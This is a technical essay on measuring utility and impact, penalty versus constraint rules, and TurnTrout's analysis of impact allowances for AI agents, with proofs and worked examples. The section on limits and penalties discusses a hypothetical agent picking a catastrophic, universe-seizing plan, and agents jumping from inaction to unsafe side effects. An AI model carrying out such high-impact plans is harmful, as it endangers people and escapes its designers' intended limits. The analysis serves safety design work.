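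Repeating this assigns scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2, 4 and 8 loaves, and the same scores to 1, 2, 4 and 8 bottles. Starting with a smaller step gives scores for the amounts in between. This produces an interval scale for bread and another for wine, although the person has only compared baskets and never judged how much better one was than another.

The two scales share a unit. According to the uniqueness theorem that Johnston states, any other scores whose sums rank the baskets the same way have the form sf + k and sg + c, with the same positive s in both. The constants k and c can differ because each adds the same amount to every basket. If we doubled only the bread scores, 2 loaves with 1 bottle would score 2 and 1 loaf with 2 bottles would score 1, although the person is indifferent between them. Because the unit is shared, it is meaningful to say that going from 1 loaf to 2 is worth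 more than going from 2 bottles to 3. Saying that something is worth its cost requires this kind of comparison.

The axioms can be false, so the theory also provides a way to test whether two contributions add. Johnston describes a listener who judges the loudness of tones while an experimenter turns one dial for frequency and another for intensity. If the two contributions add, three steps on one dial must sound as loud as two steps on that dial and one on the other.

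Real judgments of this sort are rarely exact enough for a long chain of ties. Roberts (1970), in *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?*, repeats Luce's example of a person who has a clear preference between coffee with one spoon of sugar and coffee with four. If we add sugar to the first cup a hundredth of a gram at a time, the person will be indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between one spoon and four. Small errors could accumulate in the same way along the steps of a conjoint scale.

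### Why a list of plans is not enough

The construction also requires every level of one attribute to combine with every level of the other. The robot has only three plans, whose utilities and impacts under u are (0, 0), (6, 1) and (7, 4), so six of the nine combinations of utility and impact correspond to no plan. For example, the robot has no plan with utility 7 and impact 1 to compare with the detour.

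Suppose the robot's owner prefers the detour to going direct, and going direct to waiting. Let s be the value of raising utility from 0 to 6 and t the value of raising it from 6 to 7. Let m be the harm of raising impact from 0 to 1 and n the harm of raising it from 1 to 4. The owner's ranking requires only that s > m, t < n and s + t > m + n. The values s = 5, t = 1, m = 1, n = 2 meet these conditions, and so do s = 3, t = 2, m = 1, n = 3. The first increase in utility is worth five times as much as the second in one solution and one and a half times as much in the other, so the ranking doesn't determine the ratio between them.

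Even a complete grid can leave the scales undetermined if it is finite. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies the extra conditions needed to determine them, which depend on having enough exact ties. Suppes and Zinnes give a simpler example with three items scored 1, 1.5 and 3. If we know only the items' order and which gaps are larger, we can replace the 3 with any number above 2. With 20 or more items and no extreme gaps, the same kind of information nearly fixes the scale.

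### Strength of preference

The bread score from conjoint measurement is a logarithm, so each extra loaf adds less than the last. It has this form only because we asked for scores that add up. The person may never have judged one extra loaf to be a smaller improvement than another, so the score doesn't show that conjoint measurement has recovered the sizes of differences in value, which Pareto had given up.

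Decision analysts, who help people make complicated choices, call a value function measurable if it represents both a person's preferences and their view of which improvements are bigger (Smith and Dyer, 2021, *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*). In one of Smith and Dyer's examples, a doctor with several job offers scores San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If these scores are measurable, the doctor thinks moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

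Many economists and decision theorists doubt that such judgments have a clear meaning. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if asked for one, he would ask what it meant. The judgments don't correspond to any real or hypothetical choice, which was also Allen's objection in 1935. In practice, though, people are quite willing to make them.

Confusing the two kinds of scale can lead to wrong rankings. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at q√l, where q is quality of health, from 0.2 to 1, and l is length, up to 50 years. (Their version also includes consumption.) If an analyst asks for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6. But if the scores for quality and length are to be added, the person must be willing to give up as many years to rise from 0.2 to the midpoint as from the midpoint to 1. That midpoint is about 0.447, and the person would give up 40 of the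 50 years for either rise.

Suppose the analyst uses the natural answers anyway, scales q and √l to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. Two years in perfect health score 0.60, and 12.5 years at quality 0.5 score about 0.44. By the person's own values, the shorter life is worth about 1.41 and the longer one about 1.77, so the analyst recommends the wrong one. (The equal weights are invented.)

Smith and Dyer give three conditions under which an additive value function also measures strength of preference:

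- Trade-offs among any of the attributes do not depend on the levels of the others.
- If x is better than y, then going to x from something worse than both is a bigger improvement than going to y from it.
- For at least one attribute, an improvement counts as equally large whatever the levels of the others.

The person in the health example violates the last condition, because better health is worth more to them in a longer life. (With only two attributes, the first condition is also too weak to guarantee additive scores, and something like cancellation has to replace it.)

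Most practitioners make these assumptions without stating them. A 1998 study for the US Air Force scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes, and the teams agreed on the shape of each attribute's value curve before filling in the points. The shape of a curve means little unless the value function is measurable, an assumption the study did not mention.

Smith and Dyer conclude that valuing location in money still requires the third condition, and that it makes value linear in money as well. If the doctor is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, then Los Angeles is worth an extra $20,000, which the analyst can compare with the salary lost by choosing it. But to use that figure at every salary, the analyst has to assume that the doctor would pay the same for Los Angeles however much they earned, which is the third condition again.

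### Penalties and limits

A planner who can't settle on an exchange rate between benefit and harm can instead set a limit on harm and pick the most beneficial plan within it. In 1963 Hugh Everett, a physicist who had moved into operations research, connected the two approaches in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Let λ be a penalty per unit of impact, zero or greater. In the robot's case, λ = 1/R. Everett proved that if plan A has the highest value of u − λI, then A also has the highest utility of all plans whose impact is no greater than A's.

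For the proof, let B be any plan with I(B) ≤ I(A). Since A wins under the penalty,

u(A) − λI(A) ≥ u(B) − λI(B), and so u(A) − u(B) ≥ λ(I(A) − I(B)).

The right-hand side is zero or more, so u(A) ≥ u(B). The argument works for any functions on any set of plans. For example, under u with λ = 1, the detour has the highest total, 5. Its impact is 1, and it is the best plan with an impact of at most 1.

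Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, though it may not find one. The limit in the theorem is whatever amount the winning plan happens to use. Someone who starts from a limit has to search for a penalty whose winner uses exactly that amount, and Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, note that in many practical problems there is no such penalty. (If the limit is too loose to matter, a penalty of zero will do.)

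The other engineer's scores, v, show how this happens. Wait has utility 0 and impact 0, detour has 1 and 1, and direct has 10 and 4. With a limit of 1 on impact, the detour is the best plan. With a penalty, the totals are:

| λ | Wait | Detour | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

The detour beats waiting only if λ is below 1, and it beats going direct only if λ is above 3, so no value of λ makes it the best plan. Yet neither of the other plans dominates it, which would require being at least as good on both utility and impact and better on one, because waiting achieves less and going direct does more damage.

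We can plot each plan with its impact on the horizontal axis and its utility on the vertical. Plans with equal totals lie on a line of slope λ, and higher lines have higher totals. If we lower such a line from far above the plans, the first plan it meets has the highest total. That plan always lies on the upper boundary of the plans' convex hull, the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points. At impact 1, the boundary from wait to direct has a utility of 2.5, so the detour, with a utility of 1, lies below it.

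A similar gap appears when a planner must accept or reject each project whole. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* proves that penalties can produce an optimal solution to such a problem only if that solution is an extreme point, or corner, of a certain convex set. Geoffrion showed in 1968 that if the set of options is convex and the objectives are concave, sums with positive weights reach every undominated option, except those where one objective can be improved with vanishingly little loss in the others.

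In 1965, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”* disputed Everett's description, arguing that even in simple problems the penalised versions may be easy to solve and still give no reasonable approximation to the answer. The objection seems fair to someone with a limit to meet. With v and a limit of 1, the penalties produce either a robot that does nothing or one that causes four times the permitted impact.

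Randomising can fill the gap. If the robot goes direct with probability 1/4 and otherwise waits, its average impact is 1 and its average utility is 2.5, which is better than the detour's utility of 1. Brooks and Geoffrion use linear programming to find such mixtures, and with a single limit, the mixture never needs more than two plans. They add that if mixtures are acceptable, the planner should have allowed them in the original problem. They probably aren't acceptable for the vase, because the mixture keeps to a limit on average impact but breaks the vase one time in four, while the detour never breaks it. Averaging v also assumes that v is measured on an interval scale.

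Whether some penalty makes a plan the best also depends on the utility scale. Under u, the detour's utility of 6 is above the line from wait to direct, which passes through 1.75 at impact 1. Order-preserving transformations of utility or impact can move a plan on or off the upper boundary, but they can't make a plan dominate one it didn't dominate before. On ordinal scales, it is therefore meaningful to say that no plan dominates the detour, but not that some penalty makes the detour the best plan.

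## 2020: Choosing plans by utility and impact

Designers of artificial agents often know neither the right limit on impact nor the right penalty for it. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, asked how they could choose one anyway. The post appeared on 25 February 2020 in the series *Reframing Impact* (2019). Earlier posts discuss what impact is and how to measure it. In this one, Turner assumes that the designer already has an impact function that gives catastrophic plans high scores and reasonable plans low ones.

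Its running example is Frank, an AI told to fetch the pinkest object it can find. Pinkness stands for utility and distance for impact, and some of the faraway pink objects are dangerous. Frank may bring back one of these if the designer lets it go too far, or nothing useful if the designer keeps it too close.

Designers often look for the balance by starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does what they want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that if the penalty is reduced in fixed steps, a single step can take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe. In the vase example with the scores u, the detour is the best plan when the penalty per unit of impact is between 1/3 and 6. If a designer tries penalties of 14, 7 and 0, the robot waits at 14 and 7 and breaks the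 vase at 0. Smaller steps would solve the problem under u, but not under v, where no penalty makes the detour the best plan.

### The constrained rule and the scaled rule

TurnTrout compares two rules for choosing from a finite set of plans, where plan a has utility u(a) and impact I(a), and R is the impact allowance:

- Constrained rule: among the plans with I(a) ≤ R, choose the one with the highest u(a). If several tie, choose the one with the lowest impact.
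- Scaled rule: choose the plan with the highest value of u(a) − I(a)/R.

Under both rules, raising R makes the agent more willing to accept impact. (One sentence in the post reverses this, but the rest of the post makes the direction clear.) Under the constrained rule, R is an amount of impact, such as four hours. But under the scaled rule, it is an amount of impact per unit of utility, such as hours per dollar, because I/R must be in units of utility.

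Each rule has its own impact partition. To apply the rules to an agent that learns from rewards for individual steps, TurnTrout defines utility as the total reward of an optimal policy from the starting state and impact as the total penalty along the way. Both totals give less weight to later steps.

### When one plan overtakes another

Suppose plan b has more utility than plan a and also more impact. Under the scaled rule, b is better than a when

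u(b) − I(b)/R > u(a) − I(a)/R, or equivalently u(b) − u(a) > (I(b) − I(a))/R.

Both R and u(b) − u(a) are positive, so we can multiply by the first and divide by the second:

R > (I(b) − I(a)) / (u(b) − u(a)).

The two plans tie when R equals the right-hand side, which is the extra impact that b causes for each extra unit of utility.

TurnTrout illustrates this with a choice between paid chores, where utility is the money earned and impact is the time spent. The table adds the option of doing nothing and gives each plan's total at three values of R. An hour is worth 1/R dollars, so these values correspond to $25, $11.25 and $5 an hour.

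| Plan | Dollars (u) | Hours (I) | Total at R = 1/25 | Total at R = 4/45 | Total at R = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mow the lawn | 20 | 1 | −5 | 8.75 | 15 |
| Tend the garden | 15 | 1 | −10 | 3.75 | 10 |
| Newspaper route | 45 | 4 | −55 | 0 | 25 |

Mowing becomes better than doing nothing when R exceeds 1/20, and the newspaper route becomes better than mowing when R exceeds (4 − 1)/(45 − 20) = 3/25. So a person does nothing if they value an hour at more than $20, mows if they value it at between $8.33 and $20, and delivers newspapers if they value it at less than $8.33. Gardening is never the best choice, because it takes as long as mowing and pays less.

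The newspaper route is better than mowing only for someone whose time is worth less than about $8.33 an hour, because the route takes three more hours and pays $25 more. The route's average pay of $11.25 an hour is easily mistaken for this boundary, but when time is worth that much, mowing is ahead by 8.75.

### Properties of the two partitions

Under the scaled rule, no plan can be best, stop being best and then become best again as R increases. This follows from comparing a plan a with each of its rivals. A rival with more utility and more impact beats a above some value of R, and a rival with less of both beats it below some value. Any other rival beats a at every R or at none. So the values of R at which a is at least as good as a given rival form a single interval, possibly an empty one. Plan a is best where all these intervals overlap, and that overlap is also an interval.

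Under the constrained rule, a plan can be chosen only if its impact is at most R. As R increases, the plan stops being chosen once R is large enough to allow a plan with higher utility. Every larger R also allows that better plan, so the first plan can't be chosen again.

The scaled rule needs no procedure for breaking ties. A plan's total is a linear function of 1/R, and two different lines cross at most once, so plans with different scores tie at no more than one value of R. Just above that value, the plan with more utility ranks higher.

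At very small R, the agent picks the plan with the least impact, or the one with the highest utility if several tie. Any plan with more impact and more utility overtakes it at some positive R. There are finitely many of these values, so one of them is the smallest, and below it the agent picks the least-impact plan. By the same argument, there is a largest value of R at which the plan with the highest utility overtakes another plan. Above that value, the agent always picks the highest-utility plan and uses impact only to break ties.

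The first interval can be extremely short. TurnTrout compares a plan with utility 0 and impact 0.99 to one with utility one billion and impact 1. The lower-impact plan comes first, but the other overtakes it at R = 0.01/1,000,000,000, or 10⁻¹¹. A designer who started even at R = 0.001 would never see the lower-impact plan.

Any plan that appears in the scaled partition also appears in the constrained one. By Everett's theorem, a plan chosen under an impact penalty has the highest utility of all plans with no more impact. No plan with the same utility can have less impact, since it would score higher under the penalty. So the constrained rule selects the plan when R equals its impact, or when R is small enough if its impact is zero.

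The converse is false. Suppose there is also a babysitting job that pays $30 for three hours. It is the best choice when the limit is three hours. Under the scaled rule, it would overtake mowing at R = 2/10, but the newspaper route has already done so at R = 3/25, so babysitting is never the best choice under that rule.

The plans in the constrained partition are exactly those that no other plan dominates. If b dominates a, then b is available whenever a is, and the rule prefers b. If no plan dominates a, the rule chooses a when R reaches a's impact. The post states this slightly too broadly, because it counts a plan as dominated only if another has strictly more utility without more impact. By that definition, a two-hour job that pays $20 would be undominated, but it is never in the partition because mowing earns the same in half the time.

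Researchers who study agents with several objectives divide options in the same way. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a designer who knows only that the agent's overall score rises with each objective must keep every undominated policy. If the designer also knows that the score is a weighted sum, the policies on the convex hull are enough.

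The scaled rule skips some plans, and whether this matters depends on why the designer uses it. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) treats the skipped options as irrelevant, which is reasonable if the designer values the objectives at a fixed exchange rate. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to favour extreme solutions and are therefore risky when nobody knows the shape of the set of options. The warning seems more relevant to side effects, where the exchange rate is often a guess.

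Both partitions list their plans in the same order, because each new winner has more utility and more impact than the one before. So if the constrained rule reaches a reasonable plan before any catastrophic one, the scaled rule can't reverse their order, though it can skip the reasonable plan, as it skips the detour under v. The partitions also share their first and last plans, so if one has more than one interval, so does the other.

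### Why later switches cost more

TurnTrout calls one of the results "deals get worse over time". Under the scaled rule, each boundary between two winning plans equals the extra impact per extra unit of utility from switching between them. The boundaries increase from left to right, so each switch adds more impact per unit of utility than the last. In the chores example, the first switch takes 1/20 of an hour per extra dollar and the second takes 3/25 of an hour.

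A slightly more general version explains the mistake about the newspaper route. Let a be the current plan, and let b and c be two alternatives with more impact, c having more utility than b. Then

(I(c) − I(a)) / (u(c) − u(a))

is a weighted average of the cost per unit of utility of going from a to b and that of going from b to c, where the weights are the two gains in utility. If b overtakes a before c does, the step from a to b is cheaper than this average, so the step from b to c must be more expensive. Going from nothing to newspapers costs 4/45, about 0.089 of an hour per dollar. That lies between the 0.05 for the step to mowing and the 0.12 for the step from mowing to newspapers.

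TurnTrout connects this result with diminishing returns. The result holds whatever the numbers are, even if the available jobs pay better the longer they last. If the newspaper route paid $100, it would overtake doing nothing at R = 0.04, before mowing could at R = 0.05. Mowing would drop out of the partition, leaving only one switch. The result doesn't show whether real tasks have diminishing returns, because the scaled rule leaves out any plan that would break the pattern.

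### Building the scaled partition

The switching formula gives a way to construct the whole partition:

1. Remove the dominated plans.
2. Start with the plan that has the least impact.
3. For each plan with more utility than the current one, calculate the R at which it would overtake the current plan.
4. The smallest of these values is the next boundary, and the plan that produces it is the next winner. If several plans produce the same value, take the one with the most utility, since the others are optimal only at that single point.
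5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no plan has more utility than the current one. The last plan's interval has no upper end.

Step 1 removes gardening from the set of three chores and the option of doing nothing. Starting from doing nothing, mowing has a switching value of 1/20 and newspapers 4/45, so mowing, which has the lower value, comes next. Only newspapers then remain, with a switching value of 3/25 from mowing.

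Health economists use nearly the same procedure to choose between treatments. *Optimization of Elderly Influenza and Pneumococcal Immunization Programs in Beijing, China* measures benefit in quality-adjusted years of life and lists the vaccination strategies in order of cost. It removes dominated strategies, then any strategy that gains health at a higher cost per year than skipping directly to the next one. It compares the remaining cost ratios with the most that the health system should pay for a year of healthy life, which corresponds to R and is set at China's economic output per person. The study also warns against calculating every ratio relative to a single reference strategy, the method that made the newspaper route look worthwhile at $11.25 an hour.

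A health agency compares a handful of strategies, but an AI agent may have an enormous number of plans. TurnTrout's algorithm takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of plans, so nobody could run it on all of them.

Alternatively, we can bound the value of R at which a single plan appears. If plan a appears at all, it does so no later than R = I(a)/(u(a) − u′), where u′ is the highest utility below u(a). It appears no earlier than R = (I(a) − I′)/(u(a) − u_min), where I′ is the highest impact below I(a) and u_min is the lowest utility of any plan. This lower bound doesn't apply to a plan with the least impact. For the newspaper route, the upper bound is 4/25, or 0.16, the lower bound is 3/45, or about 0.067, and the true value is 0.12.

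When there are many plans, however, the bounds become useless. TurnTrout notes that if a computer stores utilities as 32-bit numbers, two neighbouring utilities might differ by only 10⁻⁷, which would put the upper bound at ten million times the plan's impact. The post therefore bounds whole groups of plans and gives a criterion for a safe gap between the satisfactory and catastrophic ones.

### A limit or a penalty

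Donald Hobson argued in a comment on the post that a limit is safer. Suppose the agent finds a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, probably by taking over the universe. This plan scores higher than doing nothing under the scaled rule once R passes 10⁻⁹⁵⁰, but the agent can't choose it under the constrained rule until R reaches 10⁵⁰.

TurnTrout replied that utility lies between 0 and 1, which does help. If doing nothing has zero impact, a plan b overtakes it when R reaches I(b) divided by the difference in their utilities. That difference is at most 1, so the scaled rule can't choose b until R is at least I(b), the value at which the constrained rule first allows it. TurnTrout prefers the scaled rule partly because catastrophes tend to appear at higher values of R under it.

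But it matters how the utilities get into that range. Suppose there is also a reasonable plan with utility 10 and impact 1. If we divide all utilities by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the catastrophe has utility 1 and overtakes doing nothing at R = 10⁵⁰. The reasonable plan has a utility of only 10⁻⁹⁹⁹ and doesn't overtake doing nothing until R = 10⁹⁹⁹, so as R increases, the catastrophe is the first plan the agent carries out. If we instead replace each utility u by u/(1 + u), which also preserves the order, the reasonable plan has a utility of about 0.91 and overtakes doing nothing at R = 1.1. The catastrophe has a utility just below 1 and doesn't overtake the reasonable plan until R is about 10⁵¹.

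Simply changing the units therefore doesn't answer Hobson's objection. To answer it, the designer needs a utility function on which reasonable plans already achieve a good share of the maximum. TurnTrout's reply relies on the gap criterion, which includes a condition of this kind.

TurnTrout also mentioned theoretical reasons against constraints but did not give them in the reply. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* later described a setting in which a trade-off is the right solution. The agent starts with an imperfect objective and learns its true one later. Until then, it does best by weighing reward on the imperfect objective against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks. This result supports the scaled rule for impact functions that measure lost abilities, but not necessarily for others.

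### Changing the scales

The post lists several changes of scale that leave a partition unchanged. Adding a constant to every utility has no effect under either rule. Multiplying u and I by the same positive number leaves the scaled partition unchanged, because it multiplies every total by that number. Adding a constant to every impact also leaves the scaled partition unchanged, as long as no impact becomes negative. Multiplying u alone by a positive number s divides each boundary by s. For example, stating the pay for the chores in cents changes the boundaries from 1/20 and 3/25 to 1/2000 and 3/2500, but the plans win in the same order.

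For the constrained partition, the post says that multiplying u by a positive number changes nothing, and that multiplying I by a positive number preserves the relative lengths of the intervals. In fact, any order-preserving transformation of u leaves the constrained partition unchanged, because utility doesn't affect which plans are within the limit, and choosing the best of those plans requires only their order. Ties in utility remain ties, so the rule still breaks them by impact.

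Any order-preserving transformation g of the impacts only moves the boundaries. As R increases, the plans still become available in the same order, and plans that became available together still do. If a plan used to start winning at R = I(a), it now starts at R = g(I(a)). With the original chores, the constrained boundaries are at 1 and 4 hours. Squaring the hours moves them to 1 and 16, so mowing's interval becomes five times as long, but nothing, mowing and newspapers still win in that order. (If g raises the lowest impact from zero to a positive number, the limit excludes every plan when R is below that number. The post assumes that the agent then does nothing.)

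The two engineers in the vase example can therefore use the constrained rule without settling their disagreement. Under both u and v, the robot waits when R is below 1, takes the detour when R is at least 1 but below 4, and goes direct when R is 4 or more. The engineers still need to agree on the impacts, or at least convert the limit whenever they change the impact scale.

The scaled rule does not protect them in this way, since changing from u to v removes the detour. The post ends with an exercise on this case, which is to show that for any order-preserving change of utility, some order-preserving change of impact restores the original scaled partition.

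## Replacing one utility function by another without changing the chosen plans

TurnTrout's exercise is to prove that, for any finite set of plans, if u′ keeps the order of u, then some impact function I′ keeps the order of I and, together with u′, gives the original scaled partition. Likewise, a suitable order-preserving change of utility can make up for any order-preserving change of impact.

### Changing utility alone

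Without a new impact function, the partition can change. Suppose we square the pay for the chores and leave the hours as they are.

| Plan | Pay (u) | Squared pay (u′) | Hours (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tend the garden | 15 | 225 | 1 |
| Mow the lawn | 20 | 400 | 1 |
| Newspaper route | 45 | 2025 | 4 |

With squared pay, the newspaper route becomes better than doing nothing at R = 4/2025, or about 0.0020, while mowing does so only at 1/400, or 0.0025. So the newspaper route is best from 4/2025 onwards and mowing is never best, although it was best between 1/20 and 3/25 with the original pay. This happens because squaring multiplies the difference in pay between doing nothing and mowing by 20, but multiplies the difference between mowing and the newspaper route by 65.

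In *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, Neussel and Stein (2026) study problems in which every objective is minimized. They identify which order-preserving changes to the separate objectives ensure, for any set of options, that every option selected by some weighted sum before the change is still selected by some weighted sum afterward. Among differentiable changes, these are exactly the convex ones. An agent maximizes utility, so the condition for utility is concavity, which means that each extra unit of the old score adds no more to the new score than the unit before. The condition for impact is still convexity because impact is minimized.

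A tangent line shows why concave changes of utility are safe. Suppose plan a wins at R, so that u(b) − u(a) ≤ (I(b) − I(a))/R for every other plan b. A concave function f lies on or below its tangent at u(a). If the tangent has a positive slope s, then

f(u(b)) − f(u(a)) ≤ s(u(b) − u(a)) ≤ (I(b) − I(a)) × s/R,

so a wins under the new utilities when the allowance is R/s. If we take square roots of the pay, for example, mowing overtakes doing nothing at about 0.22 and the newspaper route overtakes mowing at about 1.34. The boundaries move, but the same plans win in the same order.

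For the converse, Neussel and Stein construct three options that lie on a straight line and so all tie at one exchange rate. A change of scale that bends the wrong way can push the middle option behind the line between the other two, and then it is not chosen at any exchange rate. The change from u to v does this to the detour in the vase example.

Order-preserving changes to the objectives can also make more options attainable. *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) cites an earlier result by White for finite sets of options. If all objectives are positive and are to be minimized, raising them to a high enough power ensures that every undominated option minimizes their weighted sum for some weights.

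The detour under v is a small example. Waiting, the detour and going direct have utilities of 0, 1 and 10, which fall short of 11 by 11, 10 and 1. Adding one to each impact gives 1, 2 and 5. Squaring both lists and putting a minus sign on the squared shortfalls gives new utilities of −121, −100 and −1, and new impacts of 1, 4 and 25. The detour then has 21 more units of utility than waiting and 3 more of impact, and going direct has 99 more units of utility than the detour and 21 more of impact. So the detour is best when R is between 3/21 and 21/99, or roughly 0.14 to 0.21, although the plans are still in the same order by utility and by impact.

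None of these changes alters which plans are undominated, as Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, prove for any number of objectives. Neussel and Stein (2025), in *On image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, show that among smooth, reversible changes of all the scores together, only those that transform each score separately (apart from possibly swapping them) preserve the undominated options of every problem. Replacing u by u − I, for instance, mixes the two scores. In the vase example, it lowers the detour's utility to 5 and that of going direct to 3, so the detour now dominates going direct, which it did not before.

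### The proof

We treat plans with the same utility and impact as one plan. We list the appearing plans in order of increasing utility as a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, and write uᵢ and Iᵢ for the utility and impact of aᵢ. Impact also increases along this list, as *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves for any two objectives.

Let rᵢ be the value of R at which aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ tie:

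rᵢ = (Iᵢ − Iᵢ₋₁)/(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁).

These switching points are positive, and because deals get worse over time, they never decrease along the list. Two neighbouring switching points are equal when three plans lie on one line in a plot of utility against impact. The middle plan is then optimal only at the value of R where all three tie. It stays in the list and needs no special treatment.

Now give the appearing plans their new impacts:

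I′₀ = 0, and I′ᵢ = I′ᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ(u′ᵢ − u′ᵢ₋₁).

Since rᵢ is positive and u′ keeps the order of u, every step is positive. The new impacts therefore increase along the list, as the old ones did, and aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ again tie at rᵢ.

Keeping the switching points rᵢ unchanged is enough to keep the same winners within the list. At any R, aᵢ has a higher total than aᵢ₋₁ if rᵢ is below R, an equal total if rᵢ is R, and a lower total if rᵢ is above R. Since the switching points never decrease along the list, the totals rise, possibly stay level for a while, and then fall. The position of the peak depends only on R and the switching points.

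We still have to assign new impacts to the plans that were never chosen, and check that they are still never chosen. Let b be such a plan. Its impact is at least that of a₀, which has the least impact of all plans.

- If b has the same impact as some aᵢ, give it the impact I′ᵢ. It has less utility than aᵢ, since otherwise it would tie with aᵢ or beat it at every R. Under u′ it still has less utility, so it loses to aᵢ at every R.
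- If b has more impact than aₙ, give it any new impact above I′ₙ, keeping the original order among such plans. No plan has more utility than aₙ, so b loses to aₙ at every R.
- If b's impact lies between those of aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ, give it a new impact just below I′ᵢ.

The utilities determine how close "just below" has to be. A plan b between aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ has less utility than aᵢ, since otherwise it would beat aᵢ at every R by having less impact and at least as much utility. Let g = u′ᵢ − u′(b) > 0, and choose I′(b) so that I′ᵢ₋₁ < I′(b) < I′ᵢ and I′ᵢ − I′(b) < rᵢg. At R = rᵢ, aᵢ then has g more utility than b and an extra penalty of less than g, so aᵢ beats b. Raising R reduces the extra penalty, so aᵢ also beats b at every larger R.

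For smaller R, we compare b with aᵢ₋₁. The plans aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ tie at rᵢ, so aᵢ₋₁ also beats b there. Lowering R makes impact count for more, and aᵢ₋₁ has less impact than b, so aᵢ₋₁ beats b at every smaller R. Hence b is never chosen. If several plans lie between aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ, rᵢg has a smallest value among them because the set is finite. Placing all of them within that distance of I′ᵢ, in their original order, completes the proof.

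### The chores and the vase again

With squared pay, the new impact of mowing is 1/20 × 400 = 20, and the new impact of the newspaper route is 20 + 3/25 × (2025 − 400) = 215. Gardening takes as long as mowing, so its new impact is also 20. Mowing still overtakes doing nothing at 20/400 = 1/20, and the newspaper route still overtakes mowing at 195/1625 = 3/25.

Adding the babysitting job, which pays $30 for three hours, shows that the new impact matters even for a plan that is never chosen. Its squared pay is 900, so its new impact must be greater than 215 − 3/25 × (2025 − 900) = 80. Any value between 80 and 215 leaves the chosen plans unchanged. An impact of 50 would also keep the plans in order, but babysitting would then be the best choice from R = 0.06 to about 0.147.

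The engineers in the vase example can use the same method. With the first engineer's scores u, the robot switches from waiting to the detour at 1/6, and from the detour to going direct at 3. To copy these choices with v, the second engineer can set the impacts to 0 for waiting, 1/6 for the detour and 1/6 + 3 × 9 = 163/6 for going direct. This raises the impact of going direct from four times that of the detour to 163 times.

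The theorem holds whether or not the partition it preserves is a good one, so the first engineer can also copy the second, whose robot never takes the detour. With the scores u, the robot switches from waiting to going direct and breaking the vase at R = 0.4 if the impacts are 0 for waiting, 2.6 for the detour and 2.8 for going direct.

The proof hardly uses the original partition, requiring only a list of undominated plans that begins with the least impact and ends with the highest utility, and positive switching points that never decrease. For any such list and switching points, some order-preserving impact function gives exactly that partition. With the original pay, for example, impacts of 0, 1, 2 and 5 for doing nothing, mowing, babysitting and newspapers make babysitting the best choice between R = 0.1 and R = 0.2.

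The theorem guarantees only that a suitable I′ exists for every u′. A designer who switches to u′ has no reason to expect the impact function already in use to be suitable. To build a suitable one, the designer needs the old switching points, and calculating those requires either the old utilities or a record of which plans were chosen at each R.

### Starting from a change of impact

Suppose instead that someone has changed the impacts to I′, keeping their order, and we want utilities that restore the partition. Choose any number for u′₀ and set

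u′ᵢ = u′ᵢ₋₁ + (I′ᵢ − I′ᵢ₋₁)/rᵢ.

Neighbouring plans again tie at the old switching points, so the argument about the peak of the totals applies unchanged. The plans that never appeared now get their places by utility instead of impact:

- A plan with the same utility as some aᵢ gets the utility u′ᵢ. It has more impact than aᵢ, so it always loses to it.
- A plan with less utility than a₀ gets a utility below u′₀, in the original order. It has at least as much impact as a₀, so it always loses to a₀.
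- A plan b with utility between those of aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ gets a utility just above u′ᵢ₋₁. It has more impact than aᵢ₋₁, and a small enough gain in utility doesn't make up for that at R = rᵢ or below. Above rᵢ, it loses to aᵢ.

Here "small enough" means less than (I′(b) − I′ᵢ₋₁)/rᵢ. No plan has more utility than aₙ, so this covers all of them.

If we square the hours, the newspaper route's impact rises from 4 to 16 and the other impacts stay the same. To preserve the chosen plans, mowing can keep its utility of 20 and gardening its 15, but the newspaper route needs 20 + 15/(3/25) = 145. With the original pay of $45, the newspaper route would not overtake mowing until R = 15/25 = 0.6.

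### The same winners but different runners-up

The theorem does not cover the order of the plans that are not chosen. At R = 0.1, mowing ranks first under both sets of scores, but the rest of the ranking changes.

| Plan | Old total, u − I/R | New total, u′ − I′/R |
|---|---|---|
| Mow the lawn | 10 | 200 |
| Newspaper route | 5 | −125 |
| Tend the garden | 5 | 25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If rain cancels both outdoor jobs, someone using the old scores delivers newspapers, while someone using the new ones stays at home. So the new impact function preserves the choice for one particular set of plans, and removing a plan can make the choices differ again.

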